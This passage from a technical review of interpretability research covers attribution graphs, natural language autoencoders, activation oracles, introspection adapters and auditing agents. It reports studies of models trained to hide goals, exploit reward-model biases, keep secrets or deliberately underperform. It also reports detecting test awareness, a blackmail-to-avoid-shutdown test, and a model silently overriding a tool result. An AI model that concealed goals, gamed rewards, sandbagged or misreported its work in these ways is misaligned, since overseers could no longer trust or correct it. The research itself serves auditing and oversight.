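Error terms are nodes with no incoming arrows, so a trace that reaches one stops there. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input through features alone, and the rest passed through error terms. They also tried a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't find what triggered the refusal. Unusual prompts like this are often the most important ones when checking a model's safety, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

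A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. The model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan because those features are off, so they don't appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Anthropic reports that activating the "known answer" features made the model claim that Batkin plays chess. Comparing prompts works well when a researcher can think of a suitable second prompt, but nobody has a reliable way to search the millions of inactive features without one.

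The copy may also skip steps that the model takes. Because a cross-layer feature can write to several layers, one feature can reproduce what the model does in two stages, and the penalty on active features favours using one. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes such transcoders miss features in the middle layers. In its example, a transcoder with a single layer of features reconstructs the outputs perfectly although the real circuit has two steps. Work on further examples was still under way when the post was written. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. They consider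 the shorter graph easier to read but less certain to match the model.

### What a graph lets someone predict

A graph is best at predicting the effects of interventions, and only near the point of the change. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph with how much ablating the first changed the second in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they made the same changes in the copy and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

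Their study of addition shows how a plausible prediction can fail. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the answer by one route, works out its last digit by another, and combines the two into 95. When the researchers inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should make the model add 6 and 6 in that column and answer 92, but it answered 91.

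Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how the model adds two particular numbers, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Combining graphs is difficult because the same idea may involve different features in different prompts. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

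Lindsey and colleagues traced a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, and found features related to the goal that were active in every conversation they tested. But they warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism, so a safety check that finds nothing should only slightly reduce concern about a model.

### Open tools and replications

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, that lets outside researchers use the method. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows program built it with Decode Research. It computes graphs, displays them for labelling and runs interventions. It needs trained transcoders, but these already exist for several small open models, so users can skip the training, which takes the most resources. Neuronpedia also lets people make graphs in a web browser, and they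 had made more than 7,000 by the time of the joint report.

Replications have mostly supported the original findings. Researchers found both the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and the shortcut in Gemma 2 2B, so the result is less likely to be specific to Claude or to Anthropic's software. EleutherAI, a research group, wrote a separate library.

Goodfire also wrote its own version. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies it to the kind of sentence about a war's dates that researchers had already explained in GPT-2. The features were sensible but gave a somewhat different picture from the earlier circuit. Many worked only for a narrow range of years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help to find a later date. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that transcoders may break up a general mechanism into many special cases. Other researchers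 have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of addition show what look like tables of separate sums.

### Handing the grouping to a language model

By 2026, researchers had begun to automate the slowest manual step. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph and sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about $0.05 for a graph of 40–80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585. They read Lindsey and colleagues as saying that a person would need one to two hours to annotate a graph fully.

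They tested the program on 100 questions like the Dallas one, using Gemma 2 2B. It found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the right features were present but the program failed to group them. Inhibiting the supernodes it found made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely.

The researchers also asked a language model which of ten features belonged to a group, given only the group's description. It chose correctly 67% of the time for groups made by people and 83% for automated groups of roughly similar size, compared with 10% expected by chance. The test measures how well the features' descriptions fit together, but people sometimes have good reason to group features whose descriptions differ, such as features for words that matter only for their first letter. On arithmetic, the automated labels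 were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about.

The larger gain may be in choosing which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, which would cost about $50 at their lower price. Doing this by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Another model selected ten graphs for human review, and the researchers found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features about rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Nobody checked the 990 graphs that the other model rejected, so they may have contained more discoveries.

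Other 2026 projects extend what researchers can trace. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) uses *circuit-tracer* to follow how the model builds a concept that a probe detects, whereas the original graphs ended at an output token. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders at larger scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, though human experts still have to derive the final circuit.

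These advances haven't yet brought the method to large models or long prompts. The image study's model has four billion weights and Patel and colleagues' has two billion. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which groups features in another way, also limits its evidence to Gemma 2 2B and short factual prompts. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 feature nodes before pruning, and a 10,000-token prompt would have over two million. Ameisen and colleagues can reduce the computation by starting at the output and following only the most influential nodes. But every node they leave unexplored counts as an error, so following fewer nodes leaves more of the answer unexplained.

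## Using a second model to describe internal states

A trained researcher needs an hour or two to read an attribution graph, which explains only one token. Reading a paragraph of English about the same token takes a minute or two. Several teams have therefore trained language models to describe activations in English or answer questions about them. Their output is fluent and often useful, but some of it is false, and readers can't tell which parts from the text alone.

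### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic published one of these methods in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of the model under study. One copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies activations from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The other two copies learn to translate:

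1. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it, up to about 500 tokens in total.
2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads those passages and computes an activation $\hat{h}$.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error, $L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$.

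The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that lead to small errors. The researchers measure success by the share of variation that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 1.0 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

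This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each token, and later penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. They had asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" at that point, so the verbaliser starts by imitating another model's guesses, which they acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

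For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, on top of the initial training.

### Why a false description can give a good reconstruction

The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a false description, as long as the description identifies the activation. This is the main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). Suppose the verbaliser outputs "mentions King Jungjong" whenever the activation comes from a text about Korean court history. The reconstructor can learn which activations go with that phrase and rebuild them well, even when the source text mentions no king.

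There is some evidence of this gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system that Chalnev developed independently. Its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the system did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) used an artificial setting in which the true content of every activation was known. When verbalisers and reconstructors were trained together, they consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

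Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information is probably not in the exact wording. This doesn't rule out the King Jungjong problem, since a false claim remains after translation. They also deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, but the results for single transcripts were too noisy to show which claims to trust.

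Their other tests used five settings in which they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the model could infer from the conversation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score on one classification test rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well in all five settings. The tests therefore show that training makes the descriptions more informative, but not that the descriptions reveal anything a reader of the prompt would miss.

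### A plausible description that was false

One of the texts Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied was about Korean historical records. According to the autoencoder's description, it referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the royal annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text didn't mention the annals, though one would expect such a text to cite them. The researchers caught the error by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every checkable claim from the description and compare each one with the text.

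Checking many texts this way showed that a description's claims about a text's general theme are true more often than its claims about names or quotations. Most false claims are still related to the text's subject. A claim that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens is more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so training for longer may not reduce it.

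These rules come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Researchers can't use the prompt to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested or plans to deceive someone. They have to run experiments, which takes much longer.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the method while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five transcripts where this happened, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In one transcript, references to Russian appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

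The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples. This is the most convincing corroboration because the descriptions had led them to a specific, unusual prediction that could easily have been wrong.

A second investigation used an arithmetic problem with the answer 491. The researchers had rigged a calculation tool to return 492, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, and that the model attended to that earlier answer more strongly than to the tool's output. The descriptions also referred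 to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, but the graph doesn't show whether that interpretation is right.

The third finding was that the model may recognise a test without writing that it does. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, but chose not to. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but one description of its internal state read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers then took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of a test if the description of any of them referred to one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that the model was counted as aware on 26% of problems in the coding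 benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% of the time in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

No one can look up what the model "believed", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should:

- It was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.
- It rose when they pushed the model's activations toward a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way.
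- On 11 evaluations, it fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they argue that the results would be the same if the activations recorded only that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark. This matters for prediction, because a model that notices artificial prompts won't necessarily behave differently on a natural one. The measured rate of suspicion is also unreliable. On the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion in writing more often than the descriptions revealed it, apparently because 50 tokens from a long answer usually missed the relevant passage.

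### Editing a description to change the answer

Researchers can also test a description by changing it. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit references to mouse references, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

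The researchers then tried a case closer to a safety problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description led to more odd answers. Šekrst and Geld think this shows that the edited state affects the choice. They don't think it shows that the state is a belief about rewards, because the edit might work like an extra instruction in the prompt. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

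### Investigating a deliberately misaligned model

The audit cases are ones where the method proved useful, so they don't show how often it fails. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the autoencoder to an AI agent and had it investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a known flaw. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 such biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them while hiding why.

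The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use tools. It won if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

Two details affect how far this result applies to a real audit. When agents could search the text that contained the invented documents, they often found the documents almost at once, and the autoencoder gave no benefit. The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model revealed the connection to reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through revealed individual biases but not what they had in common. The researchers chose the earlier layer because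 previous work had found a relevant feature there, but an auditor of a new model wouldn't have that information.

An earlier Anthropic agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, won the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It used a different model and different tools, so the similar figures don't show a lack of progress. At a 13% success rate, ten independent runs would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, but someone would then have to work out which reports were correct.

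### Asking questions about activations

An autoencoder's descriptions may not include what a researcher wants to know. The researcher can instead question an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations along with a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and answers in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, classifying texts from their activations, and predicting the words just before or after a passage.

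Training takes little compute. It took 10 H100 hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on newer H200 chips for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. By comparison, training transcoders on Gemma 2 9B, which is slightly larger than Qwen3-8B, took an estimated 3,844 H100 hours.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a model followed an encoded instruction that it wouldn't reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used internals. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracles did at least as well as the best method that used only the model's outputs.

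The oracles also often give wrong answers, and don't indicate which answers are uncertain. A question's wording can suggest an answer, which makes errors harder to spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the score by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

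A correct answer can mislead too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. The researcher would then learn only what was already in the prompt. The secret-keeping tests largely avoid this problem because their prompts don't contain the secret word.

### Training a model to report what it has learned

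An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model so that the model itself describes how it behaves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3, each to have a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one adapter that makes every version describe its own behaviour when asked. A second round of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones. The hope is that the adapter will also work on versions whose behaviour nobody knows.

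The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and are trained not to confess them. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next best method, which used only outputs, and 44% with the best earlier method that used internals. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in the Claude 3.5 Haiku game, where the agent has to find the cause behind many behaviours.

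On a Llama version of that game's model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases, whereas the model's answers without it revealed only two. The adapter never revealed the aim of pleasing a reward model. The autoencoder helped agents find this underlying cause but did not significantly increase the number of biases they found.

False alarms are the adapter's main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models trained to deliberately underperform, which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from these models, compared with 15.8% from comparable models without this behaviour. If one model in ten had this behaviour, fewer than one in five such reports would come from a model that had it.

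The method suits a company that has to check many fine-tuned versions of one model, because the expensive training happens only once. It works less well on the original model. In two tests, the adapter's output described a hidden behaviour 22% and 26% of the time when researchers had added the behaviour after training the adapter, but only 8% and 10% when it was already in the model they trained the adapter on. A developer preparing to release a new model usually needs to know about behaviours that were there before the adapter was trained.

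### Agents that run the whole investigation

AI agents can now choose tools, run experiments and write reports without a person directing each step. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes a system that has carried out thousands of investigations. It finds unexpected behaviour in transcripts, proposes an explanation, then edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. The explanations are often compelling, but its developers don't treat them as ground truth. Instead, they test other interpretability tools against the measured effects of the edits. Because the experiments only change prompts, they can support predictions about behaviour without explaining the mechanism.

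Barez and colleagues report that current tools for giving agents access to activations, such as activation oracles, have not produced clear gains. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on finding features with sparse autoencoders, reports that they often misread measurements and confuse a text's format with its subject.

In a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan argued that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing them and deciding whether to trust them. His program MechEvalAgent automates part of the review by rerunning an agent's code and checking its report against the results. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports that the average failure rate in such reviews reached 27.3% on some consistency checks and 23.3% on whether the agent had properly justified its conclusions. The code also often failed to run, for reasons such as missing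 software packages.

### How much time this saves

Descriptions save the most time at the start of an investigation, when nobody knows what to look for. A 500-token description is roughly 375 words, which a person can read in about a minute and a half. Reading the 50 descriptions used to check one transcript for awareness of a test would take 75 minutes. Reading a description for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 25 hours, so either a language model has to do most of the reading or the researcher has to choose which tokens' descriptions to read.

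The amount of computation needed is another limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, since the verbaliser would already have to write five million tokens at that length. Smaller models may reduce the computation needed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a reader with four billion weights outperformed larger ones built from the models under study.

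Checking a claim takes as long as it did before, because researchers still have to use the older methods. They needed the training data, which outsiders don't have, to confirm the language-switching explanation, and they needed an attribution graph for the arithmetic case. A usable graph takes four to eight hours of work, so one person could check one or two claims a day, while an autoencoder can produce dozens from a single page of text.

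## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from internals

Most of the checks so far have changed something inside a model and measured the effect. But a developer about to release a model usually needs to know what the unmodified model will do with inputs unlike those anyone has tested. Running the model is an easy way to check such a prediction. However, people can easily overrate the prediction, because an explanation written after seeing the model's outputs will nearly always fit them.

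### A fair test

A test that avoids this problem has four steps:

1. Write down the claim, including any thresholds, before looking at the model's outputs on the new inputs.
2. Develop the prediction method using internals from familiar inputs only.
3. Predict what the model will do on inputs of a different kind, then run it and compare.
4. Make the same predictions by a method that uses no internals, and compare the scores.

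The first step guards against luck. If a researcher tries 100 attention patterns that have nothing to do with the behaviour, about five will seem to predict it at the usual 5% significance level. The last step shows whether looking inside the model was worth the time, by comparing the result with a rival method. That method might use the model's confidence in its answer, its training settings or a prediction from another language model.

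The two most thorough studies differ in when their methods can be used to make predictions. Li and colleagues use only internals from familiar inputs, so their method could work before a model is released. Huang and colleagues develop their methods on familiar inputs but also read the model's activations on each new one. Their methods can flag a doubtful answer once a user has asked the question, but developers can't use them to find out in advance which questions will cause trouble.

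### How to score the predictions

Both studies evaluate predictions by AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a method scores each of a model's answers by its estimated likelihood of being right. The AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

For example, suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one makes six pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

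The measure depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving all five scores would leave it at 0.83, but the top score would then be 0.45, a poor estimate of the chance that the top answer is right. The measure also doesn't determine where to set the threshold for rejecting an answer.

### Which rule will a model follow?

The bracket experiment comes closest to following all four steps. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The models had 53,000 to 153,000 weights, and training them took about 25 H100 hours.

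Random variation alone could make models with the same settings behave very differently. In the most extreme case, they differed by more than 90 percentage points in how often they applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Knowing the settings was therefore not enough to predict how a particular model would behave.

Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention. A string breaks this rule at any bracket where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. They call these brackets violations, and in `(())))` they are the last two. They then measured how much attention each head gave to each bracket from the end of the string. If a head gave the six brackets 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.1 would separate the violations from the rest, so the head would count as tracking violations. The opposite pattern, with low attention to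 violations and high attention to everything else, also counted. A "hierarchical head" was one that showed either pattern on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

As predicted, 96% of the models with at least one hierarchical head applied the nesting rule to new strings. But only 68% of the two- and three-layer models that followed the rule had such a head, so lacking one was much weaker evidence that a model would not follow it. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule.

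The researchers repeatedly fitted each method on 150 models and tested it on the other 120. They also tried holding out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay. The table shows the AUC-ROC for each method.

| Information used | Settings present in the fitting data | Settings absent from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
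| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The middle row uses summary numbers, such as a head's largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. A standard classifier trained on these numbers, with no information about nesting, did about as well as the heads that the researchers had interpreted. So the internals helped predict behaviour in unfamiliar settings, but understanding them added little accuracy.

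Understanding a model's internals may still save work. The classifier has to learn from models whose behaviour on new strings is already known, and nobody has such examples for a new kind of model. A researcher who recognises an attention head that tracks nesting can guess which rule the model will follow without those examples.

### The second experiment

Li and colleagues also studied 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Each had about 19 million weights. A typical training example was "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", which becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, because in this sentence they are the same word.

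The two rules turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" All 79 models scored perfectly on familiar sentences, but they split between the rules on new ones. The models differed essentially only in their random starting weights and data order, so no one could predict the split from their settings.

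This time the sign was a head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the question began, in at least 80% of familiar sentences. The researchers varied both thresholds widely, and models with such a head always favoured the main-clause rule more on average. A lucky choice of threshold is therefore an unlikely explanation. The published rates imply these counts:

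| | Mostly followed the main-clause rule | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had the head | 45 | 14 |
| Did not have it | 8 | 12 |

Predicting from the head is right for 57 of the 79 models (72%). Always predicting the main-clause rule would be right for 53 (67%), so the head adds only five percentage points. When the researchers used the head to rank held-out models, the AUC-ROC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the general attention statistics.

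### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Some hierarchical heads hindered the rule they predicted, depending on their type. Violation-detecting heads always attend to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the string ends on one, and otherwise they attend to the other brackets. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

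Every new string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so none ended on a violation. When Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. Both types of head predicted about equally well whether a model would follow the rule, but only the violation-detecting heads helped it do so.

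Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to nest brackets, or may work on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones, so a head's role can change with the input. In the question experiment, ablating the predictive heads changed behaviour by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads seem neither to support nor to suppress the rule.

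Researchers in other fields often make predictions without understanding the causes. Li and colleagues cite genetic studies that link red hair to tolerance of painkillers. The link helps predict how a patient will respond, even though changing the patient's hair colour would not change the dose they need.

The same limit applies to models. A developer who strengthened the sign-matching heads to make a model respect nesting would probably make it respect nesting less. The developer also can't tell when the correlation will stop holding without knowing why it exists. It fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when two training settings took new values, and a new model generation usually changes far more than that.

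Testing on familiar inputs would not have revealed how much the heads matter. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Some mechanisms may have no visible effect until the inputs change. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 judged new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have been doing this on familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers. The researchers think this shortcut was left over from early in training.

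### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

Huang and colleagues start from mechanisms with a known causal role. They reason that if a model uses a certain mechanism to answer familiar questions correctly, an answer it produces without that mechanism is more likely to be wrong.

They need an explanation of the task that names an intermediate result, which they call a causal variable. In name-finding, the variable is whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. To locate it, they search for a few directions in the residual stream that can carry the variable from one prompt to another:

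$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\, r_{\text{source}}$$

Here $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ are activations from two prompts, and the rows of $Q$ are the directions. The formula keeps the base prompt's activation except along those directions, where it uses the source prompt's values. If the search has found the right directions, the model should give the answer that the explanation predicts for the mixed activation.

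Counterfactual simulation uses these directions to check a new answer:

1. Take the variable's value from the model's run on the new prompt.
2. Copy it into the runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the result is what the explanation predicts.

Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the first of two names. The researchers copy the position variable from that prompt into ten familiar ones, and the model should then answer each with whichever name comes first in it. The new answer's score is the fraction of the ten for which this happens. If it happens for only four, the score is 0.4, and the model probably wasn't using its usual mechanism on the new prompt.

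Value probing is a less demanding method. The researchers train a classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the activations along the same directions. They then use the classifier's confidence on a new prompt as the score. An activation between "first" and "second" suggests the model hasn't computed the variable clearly.

They compared both methods with the model's confidence and with correctness probes, which are classifiers trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual probe reads the last token of the prompt, regardless of its role in the computation. Most experiments tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on name-finding, price ranges, factual recall, exam questions and following an instruction. The table gives the AUC-ROC on familiar inputs and then on changed ones.

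| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign | 96% → 91% | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Name-finding, with names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
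| Following an instruction, with new wording | 97% → 92% | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

The ordinary probe did very well on familiar price questions but no better than confidence when the currency changed. When the researchers reworded the name-finding sentences, the probe scored 0.444, worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten kinds of changed input. Value probing was less consistent, scoring 0.777 on the lira questions but only 0.611 on names from another language.

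The advantage was largest for name-finding, where researchers already knew the mechanism well, and small for exam questions. Exam questions cover many subjects and share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so Huang and colleagues had only a partial explanation. They also had to know how to pick out the answer from the model's text. On the lira questions, a version of the method that compared only the first few tokens scored 0.624, about the same as confidence.

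Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The sign-matching heads were predictive even though they didn't support the behaviour, so the effect a part of a model has on a behaviour doesn't determine how well it predicts that behaviour.

The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but in use most answers to these questions would be right. A method that flags 77% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones would score roughly 0.856. Among 1,000 answers to the lira questions, about 90 would be wrong. The method would flag 69 of them and about 209 right answers, so only a quarter of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

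### Probes that predict success before the model answers

Researchers can also apply a correctness probe before the model writes anything. They collect questions, record the activations after the model reads each one, and note whether its eventual answer was right. A linear probe then learns one weight $w_i$ for each activation $h_i$ and gives a question the score $\sum_i w_i h_i$. This method doesn't require an explanation of how the model does the task, and it takes very little computing beyond running the model on the questions.

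Some of these probes carry over to new subjects. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions for three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The probes also predicted whether the models would answer other sets of knowledge questions correctly, and did so better than the models' stated confidence and methods that used no internals. When a model answered "I don't know", its probe score tended to be low. All these questions tested knowledge, so the result is stronger evidence that probes transfer between subjects than between kinds of task.

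Reasoning models are harder to predict because they may write thousands of tokens before answering, and the probe uses only activations from before they start. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting. A linear probe had an AUC-ROC of 0.64, while a small neural network using the same activations had 0.76. For models answering in the standard way, the network did little or no better than the linear probe. With extended reasoning, some of the information seems to remain in the activations, but in a form that a linear probe can't read.

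Results are worse for behaviour other than answering correctly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes that predicted, before a model began reasoning, whether it would output a particular marker. The best had a median AUC-ROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another scored 0.931 on one benchmark but below 0.5, worse than chance, on a second, so testing it only on the first would have made it look more reliable than it was.

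### Forecasting without an explanation

A developer could also skip the explanation and train a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, did this for two small reasoning models. Their forecaster starts as a copy of the model under study. It reads one question together with the model's reasoning and answer, and makes one of two predictions:

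- how often the model would give the same answer if it ran again
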